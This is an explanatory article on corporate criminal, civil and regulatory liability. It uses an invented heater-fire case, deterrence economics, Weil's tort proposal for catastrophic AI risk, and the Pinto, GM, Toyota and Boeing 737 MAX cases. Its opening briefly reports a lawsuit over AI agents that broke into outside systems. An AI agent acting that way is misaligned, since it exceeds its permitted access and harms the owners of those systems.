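# Criminal and corporate liability for dangerous technology: lessons from product safety, drugs and firearms for AI developers

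## What do criminal, civil and regulatory liability mean for a company?

Corporate liability is a company's own legal responsibility, separate from that of its owners and staff, for harm it causes or laws it breaks. It takes three forms. Civil liability means an injured person can sue the company for money. Regulatory liability means a government agency can fine it for breaking safety or market rules. Criminal liability means a public prosecutor can charge it with a crime, with or without charging the people who run it. Makers of cars, aircraft, drugs and guns have faced such cases for decades. Since 2026, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have faced them too, with criminal investigations in Florida and France and a suit in California over AI agents (systems that take actions, such as operating computers, to complete a task) that broke into outside systems.

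An invented case helps to distinguish criminal, civil and regulatory liability. A company sells an electric room heater. Over one autumn, its complaints desk logs forty reports of scorched plastic. A company engineer finds that the thermostat, which should cut the power when the heater gets too hot, sometimes sticks. A buyer in the purchasing office knows that every heater made since June contains this thermostat, which is cheaper than the one used before. The head of the heater division reads a summary of all this and decides to keep selling the heater until spring. In January, a heater sets fire to a curtain, and a tenant dies.

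### Three routes to the same company

| | Civil | Regulatory | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The injured person, or the family | A government agency | A public prosecutor |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Usually more likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| What they must show | Carelessness or a defect, and an injury that it caused | A broken rule, often without any injury | A guilty act and, for most crimes, a guilty state of mind |
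| What can follow | Damages | Administrative fines, recalls, orders to change a practice | Fines, probation and outside monitors for the company; prison or fines for individuals |

The tenant's family would bring a civil claim. They could argue negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. They could also rely on product liability, which holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defects in their products. This is often strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, so even a careful company can lose.

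Defects come in three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit differ from its intended design, such as a loose wire in a single heater. A design defect is a danger in every unit that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk they would not see for themselves. The family would probably plead a design defect, because the thermostat was a poor choice for the whole line, and a warning defect, because the company kept quiet once it had the complaints.

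They must also show that the defect was both a but-for cause and a proximate cause of the death. A but-for cause is one without which the harm would not have happened. If faulty wiring in the wall would have burned the room that night anyway, the heater is not a but-for cause. A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm for the law to attach responsibility, usually because the harm was foreseeable. Suppose a fire engine returning to the station knocks down a cyclist. The heater is a but-for cause of the injury, since the fire engine would not otherwise have been on that road, but a court would probably find the link too remote. Prosecutors must also prove causation when a crime is defined by its result, as homicide is.

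If the family wins, the company pays damages to make up for the loss. In many American states a jury can add punitive damages when a company knew of a danger and ignored it, so the complaints log matters even when the family can win without proving fault.

Regulatory liability may depend very little on the fire itself. American law requires a manufacturer to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household products, within 24 hours of learning facts that reasonably suggest a defect with a substantial risk of injury. The heater company broke that rule in the autumn, so the agency could have sought a fine and a recall even if nobody had died in January. The fine would be a civil penalty, which the company pays to the government without receiving a criminal conviction.

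### The guilty act and the guilty mind

Criminal cases require more. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, a prosecutor must in most cases prove both a wrongful act (or a failure to act where the law imposed a duty) and mens rea, the state of mind that the crime requires.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* ranks four states of mind from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The definitions come largely from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures. According to The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*, Justice Elena Kagan used them in this way:

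- A person acts with purpose who consciously desires the result. Nobody at the heater company wanted a fire.
- A person acts with knowledge who is aware that the result is practically certain to follow, whether or not they want it.
- A person is reckless who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", in gross deviation from accepted standards. This is the natural charge against the head of the division, who read the summary and kept selling.

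Negligence, unlike recklessness, does not require awareness of the risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea* describes it as failing to perceive a substantial risk that a reasonable person would have perceived. A manager who never opened the summary might be negligent but could not be reckless, unless they avoided it deliberately. American courts treat deliberate ignorance, or willful blindness, as a way of proving knowledge. Criminal negligence also generally requires a much worse lapse than civil negligence does.

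The Congressional Research Service notes that some regulatory offences, called strict liability crimes, may require none of these four levels of mens rea. For some of these crimes, American courts also apply the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which they convict a manager who had authority to prevent the violation, even if the manager knew nothing about it.

The mental requirement is usually stricter for an accomplice, someone who intentionally helps or encourages another person's crime, than for the person who commits it. American prosecutors must generally show that the accomplice committed an affirmative act of help with the purpose of making the crime succeed. Mere knowledge is not enough, according to Just Security. If a landlord used the heater to burn down a building for the insurance money, the maker would not be an accomplice, even if it knew that some of its customers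 were arsonists. The same limit protects most sellers of ordinary services.

English law is similar. Krook (2026) writes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that it requires encouragement or assistance, an intention to encourage or assist, and knowledge of the facts that make the act criminal. The encouragement can be very slight. Krook cites an English appeal court's example in which a man tells a husband that he intends to kill the husband's wife, and the husband's reply of "oh goody" would be enough. Liability therefore depends almost entirely on intention.

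A prosecutor would have to argue that the heater company itself committed a crime, probably a form of reckless homicide or manslaughter, since it didn't help anyone else commit one. The case would rest on the warnings. *People v. Knoller*, a California case that Just Security recounts, shows how warnings can serve as evidence. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large dogs with a history of aggression. In about 30 incidents, the dogs had been out of control or threatened people and other animals. Neighbours and professionals advised a muzzle and training. Knoller admitted she was too weak to hold the dogs, but she kept walking them unmuzzled through the apartment building until they killed a neighbour. The jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the long appeal that followed was about what she had to have known to be guilty of it. The California Supreme Court required awareness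 of "engaging in conduct that endangers the life of another", which is less than awareness that death was highly probable.

But Knoller was one person who had heard the warnings herself. In a company, complaints may go to one office, laboratory results to another and purchasing records to a third.

### How something without a mind can be guilty

Early writers on English law thought that a corporation could not commit a crime. American federal law abandoned that view in a case about railroad rebates on sugar. In 1904 the New York Central railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds, but it paid shippers rebates, usually of five cents. A federal statute made such rebates a crime, and a jury convicted both the railroad and its assistant traffic manager. The court fined the railroad $108,000 and the manager $1,000 on each of six counts.

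In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction over illegal rebates. The railroad had argued that the fine punished innocent shareholders, and that no board of directors could authorise a crime. The justices reasoned that civil courts already made companies pay for what employees did in the course of their jobs, even against express orders, and that criminal liability went "only a step farther". They also reasoned that rebates enriched the railroads, and that laws punishing only individuals had failed to stop them. The justices accepted, however, that a corporation by its nature cannot commit some crimes.

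Courts borrowed the rule of respondeat superior from civil law. It makes a company liable for what its employees, senior or junior, do within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. If the head of the heater division was reckless and kept selling the heaters to protect the winter's revenue, the company was reckless too.

The case is harder if the summary never existed. The complaints clerk, the engineer and the buyer each know one fact, and nobody puts the three together. American courts have sometimes treated a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. The leading decision is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), from the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. A customer, James McDonough, had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing one teller several smaller cheques at once. Banks had to report cash transactions of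 that size, but Bank of New England did not report his. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The jury acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers, but convicted the bank on 31 counts.

The bank protested that this amounted to punishing it for poor internal communication. The appeal judges replied that large companies routinely divide up knowledge and cannot plead innocence on that ground. Still, the decision supports pooling less strongly than its fame suggests. According to testimony, one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". The judge also did not let the jury infer an intention to break the law by combining what different employees knew. To prove that intention, prosecutors had to show either that one employee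 acted willfully or that the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference". Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), a law firm article, says that the doctrine appears only sporadically in the case law. A prosecutor could use the doctrine to argue that the heater company knew its thermostats were dangerous. Recklessness, which means conscious disregard of the risk, would require something more, perhaps proof that the company had never set up any way for complaints to reach its engineers.

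England started from a much narrower rule. For crimes that require mens rea, a guilty state of mind, prosecutors had to find it in someone who counted as the company's "directing mind and will". The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, the official guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, traces the test to a case about the supermarket chain Tesco, reported in 1972. A 2018 ruling about the bank Barclays required that person to have full discretion to act independently of the board in the matter at hand, and even a director did not automatically qualify. The head of a heater division would very likely not have qualified. Larger companies were harder to convict because they delegated more.

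Parliament first worked around this test by creating, from 2010, offences of failing to prevent bribery, the facilitation of tax evasion and, since September 2025, fraud. A company is guilty of these offences because of what people acting for it did, unless it had adequate or reasonable procedures to stop them. In December 2023 a second reform replaced most of the test by making companies guilty of listed economic crimes that a "senior manager" commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to run them.

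Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended that rule to every criminal offence. It has been in force since 29 June 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). If the heater division is a substantial part of the business, its head is now probably senior enough. The new rule is broader than the American one in one respect. *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that the crime need not be meant to benefit the company. In principle, a company could therefore be guilty of a fraud in which it was the victim. The briefing adds that good prevention procedures are no defence. It is unclear how far prosecutors will take the new rule, since by May 2026 they had brought no cases under the 2023 version. The rule still requires one senior person who committed the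 offence, so it does not help prosecutors when the knowledge is spread across several people. Britain has a separate corporate manslaughter statute for deaths, under which prosecutors must show a gross breach of a duty of care and a substantial failing in how senior management ran the company's activities.

Australian judges have recently tried to establish a company's state of mind without identifying a guilty individual. The High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) concerned a college whose students paid with government loans. The college removed safeguards from its enrolment process, although it knew the risk that unsuitable people, or people who did not realise they were enrolling, would remain enrolled until it could claim their fees. Two of the judges concluded from the process itself that the college had acted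 knowingly and intentionally, without attributing any particular person's state of mind to it. One of them, Justice Gordon, wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems".

This reasoning draws on Bant's theory, explained in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (Bant, 2025), that a company reveals its state of mind in the systems, policies and practices it actually follows. In the heater example, a court would look at what the company routinely did with complaints. If the desk sent each customer a refund, closed the file and told nobody, month after month, a judge might infer that the company meant to keep selling the heater regardless of the complaints. Cheong, another legal scholar, counts two other judges as supporters of Justice Gordon's reasoning. But *Productivity Partners* was a civil-penalty case about unconscionable business conduct. No one yet knows whether Australian courts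 would convict a company of a serious crime on the same basis.

### What happens to a guilty company

A company cannot go to prison, so criminal courts mostly punish it financially. American federal judges can also put it on probation for up to five years, with conditions such as a new safety programme, and can require it to pay for an outside monitor who reports on whether it is keeping its promises. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the fine may do less harm than lost reputation, shareholder suits and exclusion from public contracts.

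Only individuals can go to prison. The head of the heater division could be personally charged with manslaughter, whatever happened to the company. Under many British regulatory statutes, directors and managers are also guilty if they consented to or connived in the company's offence. Some of these statutes also make them guilty if the offence resulted from their neglect. The Crown Prosecution Service tells its lawyers not to treat prosecuting the company as a substitute for prosecuting culpable individuals.

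Many large American cases end without a verdict because the two sides make a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company pays, reforms and cooperates. The company usually accepts a written statement of what it did, which leaves it with little defence if it breaks the deal. The heater company would have good reason to ask for such an agreement in the United States, but it could not get one for a death in England, where they remain largely confined to economic crimes such as fraud and bribery, even after the 2026 reform. English prosecutors would have to take the company to court or let it go, and Slaughter and May suspect that this choice will make some prosecutors more cautious about charging companies at all.

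## Why punish companies or managers when victims can sue?

The family of the tenant who died in the heater fire can sue the company whether or not a prosecutor charges anyone. The main economic argument for punishment as well is that damages often fall short of the harm, so a dangerous decision can stay profitable even after the company has paid everyone who sued. Where damages already make the company pay for the harm it did, a prosecution seems to add little except cost.

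### How large a sanction has to be

Gary Becker's economics essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. It needs no special theory of criminal character. If a sanction S follows an offence with probability p, the expected sanction is p × S. For a risk-neutral person, the offence is no longer worthwhile once p × S exceeds the gain.

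When a company sells useful but risky products, economists usually want it to treat the whole harm, H, as a cost of production, like wages, rather than just lose its gain. The company will then pay for any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. This requires the expected sanction to equal the harm, so p × S = H, or S = H/p, where p is the probability of liability and S is the sanction. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, use this as the basic penalty for corporate wrongdoing. When liability is certain, p is 1 and ordinary compensation is enough.

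Suppose a defect will do $100 million of harm, and victims or officials trace such harm to its maker one time in four. A company that pays only compensation expects to lose $25 million, so it will not spend $40 million on a repair that would prevent all the harm. A $400 million sanction would correct this by raising the expected loss to $100 million. But a company worth only $200 million cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss stops at $50 million. It would pay for the $40 million repair but not for one that cost $60 million.

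The government could instead raise the chance of catching offenders by hiring more inspectors and investigators. Becker pointed out that this uses up resources, whereas a fine moves money from the offender to everyone else. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few and fine them enormously, but this fails when they cannot pay.

### When the company cannot pay

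Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. In *No Soul to Damn*, a law review article on corporate punishment, Coffee (1981) gave the name "deterrence trap" to cases where the fine needed to deter a company is more than it can pay. In one of his examples, a company with $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8% chance of being caught. The fine would have to be $12.5 million to cancel the expected gain, which is more than the company has. It probably could not borrow the difference, since banks hesitate to lend to a newly convicted company that may soon face lawsuits.

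Coffee thought safety and environmental offences were more likely to fall into the trap than price-fixing. Price-fixing requires employees at many companies to keep the same secret, while a company can hide a design fault by itself. People who use a toxic product may never learn what made them ill, and the company may save millions by avoiding a recall.

Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, reputedly complained that a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Its managers can be imprisoned, though, and that threat can deter a manager whose savings are far smaller than the fine. The economist Steven Shavell argued in articles of 1984 and 1985 that monetary sanctions work poorly when wrongdoers cannot pay, when they will probably escape detection, or when the harm is too large to compensate. In those conditions, prison, or safety rules that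 apply before anyone gets hurt, may justify their extra cost.

Prison has its own limits. Arlen and Kraakman note that it is expensive and that courts need to keep the longest sentences for the worst crimes. Judges may also think it unjust to give someone many years for a fairly minor offence just because most other offenders are not caught. A court can multiply a fine by four to make up for poor detection much more easily than it can multiply a prison term.

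Coffee proposed that the company itself pay an equity fine, in new shares instead of cash. If investors held nine million shares, a court might order the company to issue another million to a state fund for crime victims. The fund would own a tenth of the company and could sell its stake. The company would keep its cash, so it could still pay staff and suppliers, and the loss would fall on shareholders. Courts could also impose larger penalties, because a typical company's shares are worth far more than its available cash. Managers would also have reason to fear the fine, because it would reduce the value of their stock options and the fund might sell its shares to a hostile bidder who would replace them.

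An equity fine would make it easier to collect close to $200 million from the company in the earlier example, but it would not produce the other $200 million.

### Punishing employees as well as the company

Arlen and Kraakman explain that companies are useful targets because employees rarely have enough money to pay, and because an employer can often find and discipline the culprit more cheaply than the government can. A company that expects to pay for its employees' offences has a reason to look for the culprits and discipline them. There would be little need to punish companies if the authorities could always identify the responsible employees and those employees could always pay.

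In a 1993 article that Arlen and Kraakman discuss, Polinsky and Shavell found that punishing employees when the company is already liable helps if the employer can punish them only weakly. Usually the worst an employer can do is dismiss someone. Suppose the head of the heater division expects a $2 million bonus if winter sales hold up and plans to retire in the spring. He would lose very little if dismissed, so even a ruinous fine on the company may not change his decision, but the prospect of prison might.

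Fining employees for accidents adds less than it appears to, because companies tend to reimburse them, either directly or through higher wages.

Coffee favoured prosecuting both the company and its managers. Prosecutors can often use the same evidence against both, and each defendant has an incentive to testify against the others in return for a lighter sentence. Coffee (2022) describes managers as the group least deterred and best able to monitor and change what a company does.

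### How fines can discourage monitoring

Companies can often spot wrongdoing by their own staff before any outsider does. A securities firm, for example, can record its brokers' telephone calls, but prosecutors can demand the recordings and use them against the firm. Jennifer Arlen (1994) pointed out in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that holding companies strictly liable for their employees' offences can therefore discourage monitoring. Monitoring deters some offences but also exposes more of those that still happen. If the second effect is larger, a company saves money by not monitoring its staff.

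Arlen and Kraakman give an example in which monitoring employees reduces crime but increases the fines a company expects to pay. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect one offence in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the authorities detect half of the offences, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine makes the difference larger.

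Arlen and Kraakman propose a high fine with a large reduction for companies that monitor their staff, investigate suspicions and report what they find. To see how this works, suppose each offence does $10 million of harm and monitoring costs $8 million. These dollar figures are invented, but the numbers of offences and the detection rates are theirs.

| Fine for each detected offence | Company's expected cost without monitoring | Company's expected cost with monitoring |
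|---|---|---|
| $20 million for every company | $20 million | $38 million |
| $50 million for every company | $50 million | $83 million |
| $50 million, reduced to $20 million for companies that monitor and report | $50 million | $38 million |

Monitoring benefits society because it costs $8 million and prevents two offences that would together do $20 million of harm, but it is worthwhile for the company only with the reduced fine. That fine is still H/p, or $10 million divided by one half, so the company bears the full cost of the offences it fails to prevent. If good monitoring earned complete immunity, the company would have less reason to drop a dangerous product line or a bonus scheme that rewards misconduct.

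The remedy works only if judges and officials can tell good monitoring from bad. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that even the federal sentencing guidelines of 1991, which reduced fines for companies with compliance programmes, gave companies poor incentives to investigate and report.

AI developers face a similar choice when they decide how thoroughly to log and review what their agents do. Detailed logs help a developer notice and stop dangerous behaviour, but prosecutors can also use them as evidence of recklessness.

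### Would civil penalties be enough?

The formula does not require S to be a criminal sanction. *Corporate Crime* (Fischel and Sykes, 1996) argued that a legal system with appropriate civil remedies does not need corporate criminal liability, and that in practice such liability deters too much. A company that fears the stigma of a conviction may spend more on internal policing than the misconduct would have cost. In an article the same year, law professor Vikramaditya Khanna asked what purpose corporate criminal liability serves and answered "almost none", as quoted in *In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Friedman, 2000).

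Khanna argues that civil courts could impose any penalty on a company that criminal courts can, since legislators could attach fines, probation or the loss of a licence to a civil judgment. When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the New York Central railroad's conviction in 1909, the government had few civil means of enforcing the law against a company. Civil agencies have since gained strong powers to demand documents and testimony, and they do not have to prove their cases beyond reasonable doubt.

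Khanna (2022), in *What Rises from the Ashes?*, adds that studies of share prices show no great difference between the reputational damage from criminal and civil cases. He observes that after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, people remembered the jury's $5 billion punitive damages award, which courts later reduced, better than the $125 million criminal settlement.

This is a strong case against relying on corporate convictions for deterrence, but it does not extend to managers. Khanna's alternatives to corporate criminal liability include criminal liability for individuals. The judgment-proof problem is a reason to threaten managers with prison, but it does not help to justify corporate convictions, since a company that cannot pay a civil penalty cannot pay a criminal fine of the same size.

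Khanna allows that convictions might have a special role in assigning blame and sending a public message. Friedman defends corporate criminal liability on that ground, while conceding that civil liability may deter more efficiently. A civil award puts a price on the harm, which a company can come to regard as a cost of doing business, whereas a conviction declares that the conduct was wrong. Friedman borrows a comparison from the legal scholar Dan Kahan, in which a thief and a successful business rival may cost someone the same amount of money, but only the thief treats that person as having less worth. Friedman argues that if companies faced only civil claims, they could pay to avoid the condemnation that individuals would receive for the same act.

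Fischel and Sykes see a company as a set of contracts between individuals, so there is no separate entity to blame. Friedman replies that people see a company's character as distinct from its staff's, and that American courts protect its right to speak in political debates. Since companies help to shape society's views of right and wrong, he thinks it is fair to judge them by those views. Khanna answers that the government can express condemnation in other ways, including press conferences and prosecutions of managers.

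Friedman acknowledges that his evidence about the public meaning of convictions is anecdotal. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) argue in *Deterring Corporate Crime* that corporate liability helps to deter individual employees by expressing social condemnation, which shapes their sense of what is acceptable. This would favour criminal over civil liability only if employees took a conviction more seriously than a large civil judgment.

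### Harms too large for any company to pay

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has applied the judgment-proof problem to advanced AI. In an essay for the magazine Noema, he imagines an AI system that kills one million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the system might kill two million instead.

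*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system caused a smaller accident whose damages its developer could afford, and the accident revealed a risk of something far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened.

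Suppose a system has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster with $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. Suppose it also has a one in ten chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the danger. If courts award $1 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer expects to lose $100 million, which equals the expected harm. This is the H/p formula again, but here H is the expected harm and p is the chance of the smaller accident.

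Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two obstacles in current American law: victims generally have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. He would apply strict liability and make punitive damages more widely available. According to a Harvard College event notice (2026), the version of his proposal he presented in February 2026 also requires developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with their models' dangerous capabilities. Without insurance, many developers could not pay $1 billion in damages, even after a small accident.

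A developer might respond by preventing the small accidents while doing nothing about the larger danger. Weil accepts that this could happen, and he proposes making the punitive award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected. The award would be large if precautions against the smaller accident would also make the catastrophe less likely, and small otherwise.

Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that some catastrophes may come without warning. If the chance of a revealing accident were one in 10,000 instead of one in ten, the award in the example would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer or insurer could pay. He also concedes that liability cannot adequately hold a developer responsible when its advances push rivals to move faster and take less care. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred. A jury that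 put the chance of disaster at one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000 would award $10 billion instead of $1 billion.

Weil says that most objections come from people who doubt either the catastrophic risk or the political prospects of his plan. But Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give tort law a smaller role for a different reason. They think it can do only a limited amount to control the risks of the most advanced AI, and would use it mainly to fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the central problem that developers create risks for other people. His plan still depends on someone suffering a smaller injury before the catastrophe, whereas a regulator with the right powers could act before anyone was hurt.

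## What happened when makers of cars, aircraft and appliances were prosecuted?

American prosecutors have charged few manufacturers with crimes over dangerous products. They have usually accused those companies of hiding a danger, which is easier to prove than a crime in the design itself. The main exception is the case against Ford over the Pinto.

### Ford and the Pinto

On 10 August 1978, a van ran into the back of a 1973 Ford Pinto on a highway near Goshen, Indiana. The small car's fuel tank was behind the rear axle, where a collision could crush and puncture it. The car caught fire, and the three teenagers inside, Judy, Lyn and Donna Ulrich, died. A grand jury charged Ford with three counts of reckless homicide, and Ford became the first American carmaker to stand trial for homicide over a defective product. The maximum fine was only $30,000, but a conviction would have hurt Ford's reputation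 and helped the people suing it.

A judge limited the charge against Ford to its failure to repair the Pinto or warn its owners in the 41 days between 1 July 1978 and the crash. The jury did not have to decide whether Ford's design of the car was a crime, because the Indiana provisions that prosecutors relied on came into force in 1977 and 1978, years after Ford built it, and the U.S. Constitution forbids punishing anyone under a law passed after they acted. Prosecutors still had to show that the tank was dangerous and that Ford knew it, but the trial judge excluded most of Ford's internal documents, including crash tests on other model years.

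Ford had announced a recall in June 1978, and its lawyers argued that it had then moved as fast as it could. They also disputed causation. A hospital worker testified that Judy Ulrich, the driver, had said before she died that her car was standing still. If so, the van hit it at about 50 miles per hour, and Ford said an impact at that speed would have burst the tank of any comparable small car. The jury deliberated for four days and acquitted Ford in March 1980.

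The trial did little to make the Pinto safer, because regulators had already acted. Federal investigators had pressed Ford into recalling about 1.5 million cars before the Ulrichs' crash, and regulations had required new cars to pass a rear-impact test since the 1977 model year.

The Ford memo at the centre of many accounts of the Pinto was an analysis that two Ford analysts wrote in 1973 for federal regulators, who were considering a rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. It covered every maker's cars and light trucks, 12.5 million vehicles a year. At $11 each, the safety improvement would have cost about $137 million. The analysts estimated that it would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires, which they valued at $49.5 million, using the government's figure of about $200,000 per death. They did not discuss rear-end collisions or what Ford might have to pay in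 lawsuits, though many accounts say the memo shows that the company found it cheaper to pay for burn victims than to fix the tank. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, a 1991 article by the law professor Gary Schwartz, set out these corrections.

The corrections do not clear Ford. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California civil case, jurors heard that Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was weak and that managers had put off repairs costing a few dollars per car. In 1978 the jurors awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

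### General Motors and Toyota

The General Motors (GM) case began with an ignition switch that turned too easily. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the switch out of the "run" position. The engine then stalled, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. A GM engineer approved the switch in 2002 although it fell short of GM's specification. In 2006 he approved a stronger one without changing the part number, which misled colleagues who later tried to work out why only the older cars were failing. An engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Cobalt in 2010, discovered the change while preparing their civil lawsuit.

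In September 2015, federal prosecutors charged GM with wire fraud and with concealing a defective ignition switch from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. GM signed a deferred prosecution agreement and admitted that some employees had known by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable airbags. Carmakers had five working days to report a safety defect, but GM did not report this one until February 2014. It paid $900 million and accepted an outside monitor. A compensation fund that GM financed attributed 124 deaths to the switch.

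Prosecutors charged no individuals at GM. Preet Bharara, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, explained that federal law did not make it a crime simply to sell a car with a deadly defect. By the time of the agreement, GM had recalled 2.6 million cars and dismissed 15 employees.

Toyota had signed a similar agreement in March 2014 over cars that accelerated unexpectedly. It had recalled floor mats that could trap the accelerator and told the public that it had fixed the root cause. It admitted knowing at the time that other models had the same problem and that some pedals could stick by themselves. It had also cancelled a planned change to the pedals in American cars so that the regulator would not find out about the sticking. Toyota paid $1.2 billion. GM paid less, partly because prosecutors gave it credit for cooperating quickly once they began to investigate. Arlen and Kraakman recommend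 similar discounts, but GM received its discount after hiding the defect for almost two years.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor set off MCAS, a software system that automatically pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines made the nose rise during one sharp, high-speed turn that airline pilots would rarely make. It later extended the system to almost the whole speed range, including take-off and landing speeds.

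The criminal charge was about pilot training. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let pilots of the older 737 switch to the MAX after a few hours' study on a computer or tablet. Simulator training would have cost airlines much more and made the plane harder to sell. A group within the FAA provisionally approved the cheaper training in August 2016, when it still believed that MCAS activated only in the high-speed turn.

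That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, saw what looked like MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing admitted that the two men then deliberately hid the change from the FAA's training group, and that Forkner proposed deleting a reference to MCAS from the group's report. Other Boeing employees had told the FAA staff who judged whether the plane was safe to fly about the change. The deception Boeing admitted therefore concerned pilot training, and the charge did not cover the decision to rely on a single sensor.

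In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to defer prosecution for conspiracy to defraud the United States. The total included $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, some of which Boeing had already paid, and $500 million for the victims' families. The remaining $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, equal to Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. The penalty included no increase to reflect the chance that Boeing might have escaped detection. Prosecutors did not ask for an outside monitor, partly because they had concluded that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

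Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face charges. FlightGlobal's *Former Boeing pilot found not guilty of defrauding US government* reports that he faced six charges, two of which never reached trial. In March 2022, a jury took less than two hours to acquit him of the other four, all for wire fraud. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* explains that the case depended on whether he knew about the change to MCAS. A senior engineer testified that he had confirmed the change to Forkner by telephone, but there was no record of the call. A Boeing test pilot testified that Forkner had seen a simulator fault, and the defence produced an engineering document, sent to Forkner's group, that still described the old version of MCAS. The jury was not persuaded that Forkner knew about the change, although Boeing had already admitted in writing that he did.

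Boeing's own case reopened after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. In May, prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. In July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept a monitor (ABC News, *The judge handling Boeing's plea deal asks Justice Department to explain*). Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December. OPB's *Court rejects Boeing plea deal stemming from 737 Max crashes* (2024) quotes his objection that the deal marginalised the court in choosing and supervising the monitor. He also objected to a requirement that the choice follow the Justice Department's diversity policy.

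Under a new administration, the Justice Department offered Boeing a non-prosecution agreement. In May 2025 Boeing promised $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and the department asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Some of the families supported this, but others objected that Boeing would avoid independent monitoring, that the fine was too low, and that the compensation let Boeing pay to avoid a conviction.

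O'Connor agreed with much of this in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025). Prosecutors had once insisted that Boeing could not reform without a monitor, but now they were letting it pick its own consultant. He called their fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession. But binding precedent bars a judge from refusing a dismissal just because he disagrees with prosecutors about the public interest. He found no bad faith, so he dismissed the case in November 2025.

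The families appealed and lost in March 2026. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that victims' rights law gave it no power to review the dismissal, and that it was too late to challenge the 2021 agreement because Boeing's breach had ended it. In 2023 the same court had rejected the families' challenge to that agreement as premature, as their lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In May 2026 the court refused to rehear the case, Curley reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

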